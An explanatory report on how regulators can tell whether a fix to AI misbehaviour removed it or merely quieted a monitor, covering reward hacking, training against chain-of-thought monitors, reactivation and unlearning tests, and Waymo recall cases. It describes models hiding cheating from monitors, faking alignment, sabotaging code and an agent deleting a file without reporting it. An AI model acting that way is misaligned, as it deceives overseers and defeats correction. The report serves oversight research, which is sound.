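The experiment used only a small model, and three runs per monitor are too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs. The penalty also compared each answer only with others to the same problem, which made a low score easy to reach. But because the same method produced both outcomes, the experiment still shows that a quiet monitor does not prove that a model has been repaired.

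### Safety training that reached only the chats

A developer can also suppress a warning sign by training the behaviour away in one setting but not in another. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning (RL) to train it on real coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' aims, cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage code.

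The researchers then applied standard safety training, in which the model learns from human preferences about its answers to chat-like prompts. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer that used only conversations to find the problem and check the fix would have declared it solved.

Three other mitigations worked better. The first was to stop the model from cheating, for instance by closing the loopholes in its training tasks. The second was to make the safety training more varied, so that it covered more than chats. The third, *inoculation prompting*, was to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in that setting. The model still learns to cheat, but the cheating no longer leads to other misbehaviour, presumably because it no longer involves breaking a rule.

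These mitigations support different claims about what has been fixed. Preventing the reward hacking is the closest to a fix. Inoculation prompting leaves the reward hacking in place but removes a link between it and worse behaviour, so a developer that used it could claim to have stopped only the sabotage. A regulator would have to test both claims in agent tasks.

### Which signals the developer trained on

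To judge what a fall in incidents means, a regulator has to know whether the warning sign used to count them played any part in training. Even the developer may not know. In 2026 OpenAI built an automated system to detect when training had graded a model's written reasoning, and found that this had happened by accident in several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear loss in how well monitors worked on these models, but does not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

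Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with that conclusion. OpenAI had shown that letting graders see the reasoning made no easily measured difference to their scores, and that its general measure of monitoring stayed fairly constant during the affected training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, it had also repeated the training to check. The reviewer considered this evidence enough to remove about 80% of the added concern about deploying the models.

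The remaining concern is that training could have suppressed rare statements. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training runs. If the model had mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of those, and the grader had marked it down each time, that would be only 15 of every million training runs. This is too few to move an average, but over a very large training programme it might teach the model never to mention such a wish. The reviewer thinks it unlikely that the training made the models hide something like this, and puts the chance at perhaps 3%. OpenAI's staff also called the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. Regulators therefore have a reason to seek access to the training records, since the published averages can't show whether this happened.

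Anthropic has accidentally exposed its models' chains of thought to the reward during training more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes one error that affected about 8% of the chains of thought in training Claude Mythos. The same error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and it went unnoticed for a long time. A separate fault had already caused a smaller exposure in Opus 4.6.

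Asking only whether a developer graded the model's reasoning is too narrow, because penalising only its final answers can also change its reasoning. *Research Note: Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes a simple test of this *spillover*, which involves penalising a model for using the word "detector" in its answer and checking whether the word also becomes rarer in its reasoning. Redwood Research notes that experiments have found spillover, and that new models may inherit uninformative reasoning when developers train them on the outputs of older ones. Either effect could matter more than the small amount of accidental grading of reasoning at OpenAI.

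The developer should therefore list everything that affected the reward or the choice of training examples: monitors of the reasoning, filters on the answers, user ratings and text from earlier models. If the incident count depends on any of these, the regulator should not accept a fall in the count as evidence that the hazard has been fixed.

### Counting behaviour and disclosure separately

The regulator then needs a route to the behaviour that the mitigation did not train against. For code, it can run hidden tests, as Zhou and Tao did. For agents, it can compare the files, network logs and account permissions before and after a task with what the task allowed. With cases found this way, it can calculate two rates:

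behaviour rate = failures found independently ÷ all runs

disclosure rate = failures the model mentioned ÷ failures found independently

A developer should say whether "mentioned" means appearing in the reasoning, in the final report to the user, or in either. The disclosure rate is a narrow form of what *Monitoring Monitorability* calls *monitorability*, the degree to which an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm.

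*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which the security firm Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in a shared storage area. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Anyone counting only the agent's own reports would have recorded no incident, just as an accident register can look clean because a firm does not fill it in. Across the test's 25 scenarios, reward-hacking rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures compare different models rather than one model before and after a repair.

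A misleading account can also corrupt the independent count if people use it to check the results. In a tentative experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found cheating in roughly 10% of runs, against about 30% for Opus 5.5. Some of the flagged cases at first looked like mistakes by the grading software, because the model's descriptions of its solutions seemed innocent. The code contained different numbers from those in the descriptions, and the difference was material. A reviewer who trusted the descriptions would have struck out correct detections and lowered the rate further. (The model also cheated less when told that it was in a benchmark, so evaluation awareness may account for part of the low figure.)

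Independent tests can also misclassify programs. A program can pass two hidden tests by cheating more thoroughly, or fail them because of an ordinary bug. In one of Zhou and Tao's runs, 86 of the 113 answers counted as hacks did not simply copy the visible test's result, and the researchers did not establish what those 86 were. A regulator should have people review a sample of both the programs that passed and those that failed, reading the code or logs before the model's explanation.

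### When a quieter monitor does mean less misbehaviour

Sometimes the warning sign fades because the behaviour itself has become less common. Baker and colleagues found that a small amount of training against a monitor of the model's reasoning could improve behaviour, and that concealment appeared under heavier pressure. Suspicious reasoning should also decrease if a developer closes the loophole that made cheating possible, because the model then has less cheating to write about.

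Regulators can distinguish these cases by comparing the two rates. Suppose hidden tests find 400 hacks in 10,000 tasks before a mitigation, and the model mentions 356 of them, a disclosure rate of 89%. After the mitigation, the monitor finds only 36 hacks that the model mentions. If the hidden tests now find 40 hacks, the disclosure rate is still about 90% and hacking has become ten times rarer. If they still find 400, the disclosure rate has dropped to 9% and the mitigation has only made the model mention its hacks less often.

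Three of Zhou and Tao's six runs with the reasoning monitor came closer to the good case. These models hacked in 9% to 16% of answers, and 70% to 79% of their programs that passed the visible test also passed the hidden ones, compared with at most 3.4% in the runs dominated by hacking. The researchers also read 90 of the answers that failed the visible test and judged 88 to be genuine attempts with errors, so the models were still trying to solve the problems.

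Even so, Zhou and Tao do not claim that the monitor had brought these three models under control, because hacking might have taken over later. In another run, hacking took over only at step 96 of 120. A regulator that ran hidden tests on that model earlier in training might have found a fair amount of honest work, so regulators have reason to repeat the independent test whenever the developer trains the model further.

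## Examining the model itself: does the behaviour come back?

In a *reactivation test*, the tester trains a copy of the repaired model a little further, or slightly disturbs its internal activity, and measures how easily the failure returns. If the developer has removed the cause, the copy should learn the failure no faster than a model that never had it. If the cause is still there, the failure may return after a few dozen training examples.

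### What answers alone leave open

Testers can try only a tiny share of the prompts users might write. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) points out that the worst behaviour they find is therefore a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

A model's answers can reveal little about whether it has a hidden fault. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of a small model to show a fault, such as leaving out obvious risks, only when told that nobody would review the answers. They also trained five control models without the faults. They then tried ten known techniques for drawing out hidden behaviour and collected 100 answers per model with each. The faulty models and the controls misbehaved at indistinguishable rates.

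A tester with access to the weights can look for the fault without guessing the prompt that triggers it. The tester can retrain a copy of the model, disturb its internal activity while it processes a request, or compare that activity with an earlier version's. Chat access allows none of these tests, but some developers sell a fine-tuning service that lets customers train their own copy of a closed model without receiving the weights. A regulator could use such a service for the retraining test.

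### How to run the test

The test needs three models: the repaired one, a comparison model that never had the fault, and one that still has it. The tester gives all three the same further training, pauses at regular intervals to ask the same questions, and records the *onset*:

onset = first training step at which the failure rate reaches an agreed threshold

Testing the model that still has the fault confirms that the questions can detect the failure. The old version serves the same purpose in a replay test. Almost any model can be retrained to misbehave, so a return of the failure proves little without the comparison model.

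| When the failure returns in the repaired model | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| About as late as in the comparison model | The cause may be gone |
| Much earlier than in the comparison model | Part of the cause probably remains |
| Later than in the comparison model | The repair added resistance, whether or not the cause is gone |

The comparison model should be the same size and have similar general training. It should also start from about the same failure rate, since a repaired model that still fails 3% of the time has a head start. For a frontier model, the best candidate is probably a version the developer saved before the fault appeared. If the fault came from pre-training, there may be no such version.

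### Models that passed every static check

Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this design in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, using models they had deliberately made fragile. They altered three small open models with safety training so that each still refused harmful requests but could easily be pushed into obeying them. An openly harmful version of each was the third model in the comparison.

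They first applied static checks, which observe a model without changing it. These included direct harmful requests, *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get round refusals) and harmless questions. They also used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. None of these checks consistently distinguished the altered models from the originals.

The researchers then trained all the models on harmful examples and tested them every five steps on 60 harmful requests that were not in the training data. They defined the onset as the step at which a model complied with at least 80% of the requests. In a separate test, they left the weights unchanged and searched for a small disturbance to the model's internal activity that would make it comply.

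| Test | Gemma 2 2B: original / altered | Llama 3.2 3B: original / altered | Qwen 2.5 3B: original / altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed direct harmful requests | 0% / 0% | 2% / 0% | 13% / 5% |
| Obeyed under the internal disturbance | 3% / 54% | 9% / 86% | 48% / 82% |
| Average onset under harmful training | 10 / 5 steps | 16.7 / 5 steps | 25 / 5 steps |

Five steps amounted to only 20 training examples. The researchers first tested the models at this point, so the altered ones may have failed even earlier. The altered models might have been relearning examples used to build them, but they also failed first when the harmful examples came from a collection that had not been used to build them.

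Random disturbances of the same size made the altered models obey at most 12% of the time, so these models did not simply break down under any disturbance. The original, unaltered Qwen model obeyed 48% of requests under the disturbance, so a regulator that tested only a repaired model and saw 48% could not tell whether the repair had failed.

These results show that static checks can miss such a weakness, but not that it is common. Jiang and colleagues built the fragile models on purpose, and they don't claim that ordinary training produces them. They also examined five released models of seven to nine billion parameters (individual weights), four with safety training and one with that training removed. None of the four showed a large weakness. Qwen2.5-7B showed the clearest sign of one, obeying 16 of 60 requests under a targeted push and 8 under a random one.

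### Which repairs last

A regulator more often has to judge a repair to a known fault. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study such repairs. They built two kinds of faulty model. The narrow-trigger model cheated on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a senior researcher had endorsed that answer. The broad-trigger model had learned from insecure code and gave harmful answers to many unrelated questions.

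He and colleagues compared repair methods on how well they stopped the behaviour, how long the repair lasted under further training, and how much of the model's general ability remained. The main methods were:

- simple fine-tuning on correct answers;
- gradient ascent, an unlearning method that trains the model away from the bad examples;
- GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers;
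- PEARL, the researchers' own version of GRPO, which also starts the model partway through a bad answer and rewards it for recovering.

The table gives the results for the narrow-trigger fault in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B and the smaller Qwen3-4B. "Cheating" is the share of questions where the model answered correctly without a hint but gave the wrong answer the hint suggested when it had one. "Accuracy" is for questions without hints.

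| | GPT-OSS-20B: cheating | GPT-OSS-20B: accuracy | Qwen3-4B: cheating | Qwen3-4B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.1% | 57.5% | 19.8% | 53.8% |
| Faulty model | 70.3% | 45.5% | 71.9% | 46.8% |
| Simple fine-tuning | 5.9% | 57.2% | 3.9% | 47.4% |
| Fine-tuning to correct half-finished bad answers | 8.4% | 56.8% | 4.7% | 47.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 44.7% | 56.8% | 0.6% | 39.5% |
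| GRPO | 6.6% | 56.1% | 74.8% | 25.1% |
| GRPO after brief fine-tuning | 7.2% | 56.0% | 1.3% | 40.8% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 58.7% | 1.6% | 49.7% |

Gradient ascent on Qwen3-4B gave the lowest cheating rate in the table, 0.6%, but left the model badly damaged. The model avoided the planted answers but got only 0.7% of the hinted questions right. A regulator that asked only for the cheating rate would have picked this as the best repair.

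The original models also followed hints fairly often, so they are imperfect examples of a model that never had the fault. Several repairs brought cheating well below the original rate.

He and colleagues then tried to bring the cheating back in two ways. They trained the repaired models on up to 2,000 examples of following hints, and separately on 6,000 ordinary reasoning examples that had nothing to do with hints. These are the cheating rates for GPT-OSS-20B:

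| Repair | Before further training | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fine-tuning | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

A test with only 500 examples would have made all three repairs look fairly durable. The last column is more worrying for ordinary use, because the cheating rate roughly doubled even though nobody was trying to restore the behaviour.

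The ranking changed on Qwen3-4B. PEARL and simple fine-tuning were both at about 7.5% after 500 cheating examples, but simple fine-tuning had lasted better after 2,000. He and colleagues attribute this to the repair data, which dealt directly with the planted hints. A regulator therefore has to test the repaired model itself rather than approve a repair method in general.

PEARL's advantage was clearer for the broad-trigger fault, where the developer has no single cue to train against. After training on 18,000 more examples of insecure code, harmful answers rose from 3.8% to 14.8% in the model repaired by simple fine-tuning and from 3.2% to 6.3% with GRPO, but stayed below 2% with PEARL. Training on unrelated reasoning examples did not bring this fault back.

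One check on these results includes a baseline that began at 1.4% harmful answers, so it was presumably the original model before any training on insecure code. Its rate rose to 30% after the same 18,000 examples, compared with 13% for the model repaired by simple fine-tuning and 0.5% for the one repaired with PEARL. The repaired models resisted the fault better than a model that apparently never had it. This would reassure a regulator worried about later training, but it is evidence of added protection and doesn't show that the original cause has gone.

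Such figures also depend on the grader. With three other AI graders, the rate of harmful answers after simple fine-tuning, before any reactivation, was 3.8%, 8.3% and 12.1%. The same grader should therefore score every model in a comparison.

### Evidence that a trace remains

A quick return of the behaviour is informative only if it reflects something left over from the original fault. To test this, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained models on misaligned answers for different lengths of time. They then trained the models on harmless answers until their scores were close to the original level, and exposed them to the misaligned answers again. The misalignment returned faster in models whose first round had lasted longer.

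The scores matched before the last round, so the difference in speed must have come from something the scores did not measure. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when they retrained models to give safe answers and to write positive or negative film reviews, so the pattern seems to be a general feature of fine-tuning. They advise against auditing alignment by behaviour alone. Their experiments used models of two to eight billion parameters and ordinary fine-tuning with limited data. The theory may not hold for reinforcement learning or at industrial scale.

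Retraining too many of a model's parameters can hide the evidence of a suppressed behaviour. Kane and colleagues found that when they trained all the adjustable parameters, models with and without a hidden behaviour both learned it, and when they trained too few, neither did. They could usually tell the two kinds of model apart when training changed between 3% and 25% of the parameters. For the larger models, this was a percentage of the parameters in a small add-on to the weights. They also used this method to distinguish seven of the AuditBench models, which had been trained to deny their hidden behaviours, from the model they were built on.

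The method can also be used without a comparison model, by comparing several behaviours within one model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run computer code. Ordinary test prompts didn't reveal this, and only a large automated search had found prompts that did. Kane and colleagues trained the model to show this behaviour and, separately, to lash out at users and to recommend hard drugs, neither of which the search had found. When they trained only 5% of the add-on, false claims about running code reached 64% of the level that full training produced, while the other two behaviours reached 0%.

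If a repaired model relearns its old fault quickly but learns other kinds of misbehaviour just as quickly, the repair may have left it fragile in general. If only the old fault returns quickly, it is more likely that a trace of the fault survived the repair.

The method is still experimental. When Kane and colleagues compared behaviours within their five deliberately faulty models, it failed for one fault. That fault was leaving a task unfinished, and even the model that had it struggled to relearn it. They have not compared the method with ordinary techniques in a realistic audit. An auditor also has to know which behaviour to look for, though this is less of a problem after a reported failure.

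### Unlearning and removal

A developer may want to remove dangerous knowledge or someone's personal data from a model. *Unlearning* means training the model to lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest, without training a new model from scratch.

In 2024 Deeb and Roger tested whether such methods remove knowledge or only make it harder to reach. They fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts the models should have lost, then asked about other facts that nobody could guess from the first set. This recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. Testing on separate facts mattered because retraining on the test answers could have taught them again. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites other research with a similar conclusion, that unlearning mostly obscures knowledge, much as safety fine-tuning does.

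Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, show that almost zero accuracy doesn't prove that a model has forgotten something. In two runs, they gave a six-billion-parameter model 100 successive deletion requests, using a method that replaces the right answers with random ones. Each training update was six times as large in one run as in the other. They then briefly retrained both resulting models on the material they were supposed to forget.

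| Run and material | Original accuracy | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller updates: material to forget | 78.9% | 0.1% | 80.8% |
| Smaller updates: material to keep | 65.5% | 0.4% | 65.3% |
| Larger updates: material to forget | 78.9% | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| Larger updates: material to keep | 65.5% | 0.0% | 2.8% |

After unlearning, the model trained with smaller updates and the one trained with larger updates appeared to have lost the same amount of knowledge. Retraining restored the first model's accuracy even on the material it was meant to keep, which was not in the retraining data, so the model can't have relearned everything from scratch. Larger updates made the loss permanent only by ruining the model.

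Xu and colleagues classify unlearning by whether the model can regain the lost knowledge and whether unlearning damages its other knowledge. Developers want to remove knowledge permanently without damaging the rest, but the main experiments never achieved this. Retraining on as little as 10% of the deleted material was enough to restore performance.

In a further experiment, Xu and colleagues used a method that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the material the model was meant to forget fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and training on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. They call this "seemingly irreversible", and the caution is justified because they did not retrain this model on the deleted material, which had been the quickest way to restore the other models. Accuracy on the material it was meant to keep also fell, from 65.5% to 51.4%.

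Measurements of internal activity before retraining indicated whether knowledge would return. In runs with gradient ascent, Xu and colleagues measured how far the model's internal activity had moved from the original. The average distance was about 133 in the model that did not recover the knowledge and about 10 to 12 in the two that did. A regulator could use this distance as a quick first check, but there is no agreed threshold, and a large distance may mean only that unlearning has wrecked the model.

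Newer methods are designed to make the removal last. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, studied why harmless training data can bring deleted content back. They made a model forget the names of fictional authors, then trained it on similarly worded questions about other authors. This restored the forgotten names more effectively than training on other facts about the same authors. When they rephrased the material in many different sentence forms before making the model forget it, harmless training restored much less of it.

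*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes an addition to existing unlearning methods that acts on less prominent parts of the model's internal representations. The addition lowered the model's accuracy after relearning on all three datasets tested, including ones on hazardous biology and cybersecurity, with little or no loss of general ability.

Both results are encouraging, but they show better resistance and don't prove removal. Deeb and Roger also found signs that unlearning can look more durable when tested on recently added information than on knowledge from pre-training. The information about the fictional authors was recently added, so the rewriting method may work less well on knowledge from pre-training.

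Researchers can directly check whether knowledge has been removed only in very simple systems. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* uses a two-layer network in which researchers can read the stored knowledge from the weights and see whether unlearning removed it or only blocked its expression. Nobody can yet read a frontier model this way, so regulators have to rely on indirect tests.

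### How the result can mislead

The result can depend on when recovery is measured. Yoon and colleagues found that recovery can rise and then fall during retraining, and that an earlier comparison had trained on some datasets for more steps than others. When they used the same number of steps for every dataset and took the highest recovery at any point, much of the apparent advantage of data on the same topic disappeared.

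A repair can look permanent if testing stops too early. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that blocks internal features linked to misalignment while a model trains on harmful data. The method worked well for one pass through the data, but the misalignment gradually returned over further passes, even with a heavy blocking penalty.

Irrelevant features of the training data can also affect how quickly a model's behaviour changes. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but most of this effect came from differences in answer length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could again push the models into and out of misalignment repeatedly. A regulator should therefore check that the reactivation examples differ from the model's previous training data only in ways that matter to the fault.

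A recovered test score may not mean recovered knowledge. In one of Xu and colleagues' ruined models, a common measure of whether a model remembers its training data rose from 26.1 to 74.5 after retraining, above the original 70.8, but the model's accuracy on the deleted material was still only 2.1%. Multiple-choice scores can mislead too, because a damaged model may regain the ability to choose an answer in the right format without regaining the reasoning behind it. Testers should have the model explain its answers in free text and measure an unrelated skill. If the score for that skill rises along with the score on the deleted material, retraining may have repaired general damage.

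Developers can also train a model to produce the internal evidence that an audit looks for. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose a way for a company to show users that it has deleted their data. Their audit compares the probabilities that the original and unlearned models assign to the same text, and treats a large gap on the deleted data as evidence of deletion. If an unlearning method leaves too small a gap, they train the model to widen it. The final system still uses the original model to draft answers and rejects any draft that the audit measure flags.

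Tiwary and colleagues present this as a benefit because the company can offer evidence without revealing whose data it deleted. But the original model still contains the data and remains part of the product, so the system has suppressed the data rather than removed it. A regulator should ask which models run in the product. It should also not rely on a measure the developer has trained on, for the same reason that it should not rely on a monitor used in training.

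All this evidence also comes from relatively small models, which had between about one billion and 35 billion parameters, with most under ten billion. Frontier models may keep stronger traces of old behaviour or need quite different amounts of retraining to reveal them. Before relying on the test, a regulator could ask the developer to add a harmless fault to a copy of its own model, repair it by a known method, and show that the test gives the right answer.

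### When the return of a fault matters

Reactivation matters most for *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. Users can retrain such a model, remove its filters and share the result, and the developer can't recall the copies. A regulator should therefore treat it as a serious defect if the behaviour returns quickly under retraining, even if the model behaves perfectly on release. For dangerous knowledge, even a slow return may not be safe enough, because an attacker can train for longer.

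Customer fine-tuning of closed models carries a similar risk, but the developer can inspect the training data and test each customer's version. Filtering out harmful examples wouldn't be enough, because harmless ones can also bring the behaviour back. In He and colleagues' experiment, ordinary reasoning examples raised cheating from 5.9% to 11.1% in one repaired model. In Yoon and colleagues' work, harmless questions in a familiar form restored deleted names. The developer should therefore repeat the failure tests on each customer's trained version, and the regulator can check that it does.

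The developer's own updates also train the model further, so they could bring the fault back. A fair test of whether later versions will have the fault would train the model on the kind of data the developer plans to use, rather than on examples chosen to restore the fault. If the fault returns under ordinary updates, the developer has to repeat the repair or its checks with every release.

It matters less that the behaviour returns quickly when the model is closed, customers can't fine-tune it, and the developer monitors it. The regulator might then reasonably accept suppression as a declared control, provided the developer keeps the weights secure and tests each update.

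Even then, the result can indicate where to look for weaknesses users could reach. Jiang and colleagues ran an automated search for text that would make the Llama models obey harmful requests. It succeeded on 13 of 25 requests with the altered model and 4 of 25 with the original. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* likewise found that the success of some attacks on a model's weights or internal activity correlated with the success of prompt attacks the researchers had held back. If the behaviour returns quickly in a closed model, that is therefore a good reason to test its prompts and filters harder before accepting the repair.

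A regulator can run the test without taking the weights away. It can choose the training examples and questions, and have the developer run them on a sealed system while its inspectors watch. Retraining may turn a safe model into a dangerous one, so the developer should keep the retrained copies isolated and delete them once the regulator has confirmed the results.

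## Incidents after the fix: recall queries for Tesla and Waymo

Once a repaired product is back in use, a regulator can also learn from the failures that still occur. Ordinary use covers far more situations than any test, but failure counts are easy to misread because they depend on how much people use the product and who is watching for failures. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, has a formal procedure for checking whether a repair worked on the road, and has used it on driving software from Tesla and from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company.

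### From defect report to recall query

A recall starts with a defect report, in which the manufacturer describes the defect, estimates how many vehicles have it, gives a dated history of what it knew, and sets out the *remedy*, the repair it will supply. This puts a remedy claim on record. For software, the remedy is usually an update sent over the internet, so the owner need not take the car to a garage.

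Manufacturers then report how many vehicles have received the remedy. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla had remedied 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars in its Autopilot recall by the end of 2025, or 98.8%. That figure measures installation, so it would be just as high if the update had no effect.

NHTSA can open a *recall query* to find out whether the remedy was adequate, and can require the company to supply data. At an earlier stage of investigation, NHTSA warned Waymo of fines of up to $27,874 a day for each failure to answer, in a letter titled *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Opening a query does not mean that NHTSA has found the remedy inadequate. If it does, it could seek another recall, limit where the system may operate or have it switched off, according to safety experts cited by Krisher (2024) in *U.S. investigators ask Tesla why there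 have been 20 crashes since carmaker*.

### Interim remedies for floods and construction zones

Writing and testing a software repair can take weeks. An *interim remedy* is a declared form of suppression that reduces the danger in the meantime, usually by restricting how people use the product, but leaves the defect in place.

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo changed its maps and weather rules the same day to keep cars off fast roads that were likely to flood. All 3,791 recalled vehicles received these restrictions. But Waymo had not finished developing the final remedy, so a car that met an unexpected flood could still slow down without stopping. NHTSA marked the remedy as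 "not supplied" and required an amended report.

A second recall shows the risk of lifting a restriction too early. In April, six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones on freeways in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help its cars recognise and respond to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it had found and addressed the root causes.

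NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo began installing an update for both on June 16 and resumed freeway driving on June 25.

A car that stays off the freeway can't enter a freeway construction zone, whatever its software would do there, so the weeks without incidents under the restriction are not evidence of a repair. A regulator should start counting on June 25, when the cars could fail this way again.

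### Waymo's school-bus recall

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing or its stop arm, a folding sign on its side, is extended. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains how this feature became dangerous. A software release dated August 20, 2025, which reached most cars in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The feature could then treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way and start it moving again.

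On September 22, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped at a side street, then drove around the front of a school bus and along its far side while students were getting off. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on October 17 because of a media report about this incident (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The agency considered earlier similar incidents very likely, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

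Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and updated the affected cars between November 5 and November 17. On November 5, the company told the Austin school district in Texas that the updates were in place. The district replied on November 20, citing 19 violations, an average of 1.5 a week, according to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*. Five had occurred after Waymo's assurance, though some of those cars may not yet have received the update. In one of the 19, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

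The district asked Waymo to stop driving while students were traveling to and from school, and Waymo refused. On November 24, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether the company had developed a suitable fix and would file a recall for it. Waymo's safety board decided on December 2 to recall 3,067 vehicles. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its recent updates sufficient. Every affected car had received the remedy more than three weeks before Waymo filed the defect report on December 10.

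The violations continued. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot, where it tested two cars for four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that another two or three violations followed (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). By mid-January the total was 24. A parking lot lacks most of the traffic that cars face on the street, so even a perfect result there would have been weak evidence that the fix worked.

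Some of the violations may have had a different cause. Waymo's explanation covers cars that stopped, or were stopping, and then drove on, but Hafezizadeh said that some had not stopped at all. Education Week (2026) also reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. If any of them happened before Waymo released the new software in August, that software can't have caused them.

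### The car that stopped and asked

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents separately from NHTSA, gives a preliminary account of one incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students, with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. While the car waited, three other vehicles drove past the bus.

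The car then sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them ordinary passenger vehicles, and none crashed.

The November update may have worked as intended, since the car stopped and waited. The failure was in a part of the service that the recall did not mention. Waymo could fairly say that the defect it had reported did not recur, but the danger to a child crossing the road was the same. A regulator should therefore count every car that illegally passes a bus and sort the incidents by cause afterwards. In its December letter, NHTSA had already defined the behaviour broadly enough to include this case and asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance.

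The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. It will presumably have to consider why the worker answered wrongly and whether a car should act on such an answer when its own sensors may contradict it. Better training for remote workers would address only the workers' errors.

### What "most incidents after the fix" means

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which replaces the earlier evaluation. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, and that most of the incidents NHTSA identified occurred after November 17, 2025. According to Claims Journal, NHTSA will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents.

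Most incidents came after the fix, but that alone doesn't show that the fix failed, because the periods before and after it are very unequal. Eight weeks passed between September 22, the date of the first event that Waymo linked to the defect, and the end of the update. Almost 51 weeks passed between the end of the update and the opening of the query. If there had been 10 incidents in the first period and 20 in the second, two-thirds would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate had fallen by 68%, from 1.25 to about 0.4.

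Outsiders can't calculate the rates because NHTSA treats the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents it counted came after the update shows that cars kept passing school buses, but it doesn't show how much the update helped.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*, adds that the company supports further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that changes over time.

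The absence of citations could be strong evidence that the fix worked, because at 1.5 violations a week, Austin alone would have recorded about 15 in ten weeks of school. But a citation requires someone to detect the violation and decide to issue one, and the period since March includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs the camera records and the number of school buses the cars encountered.

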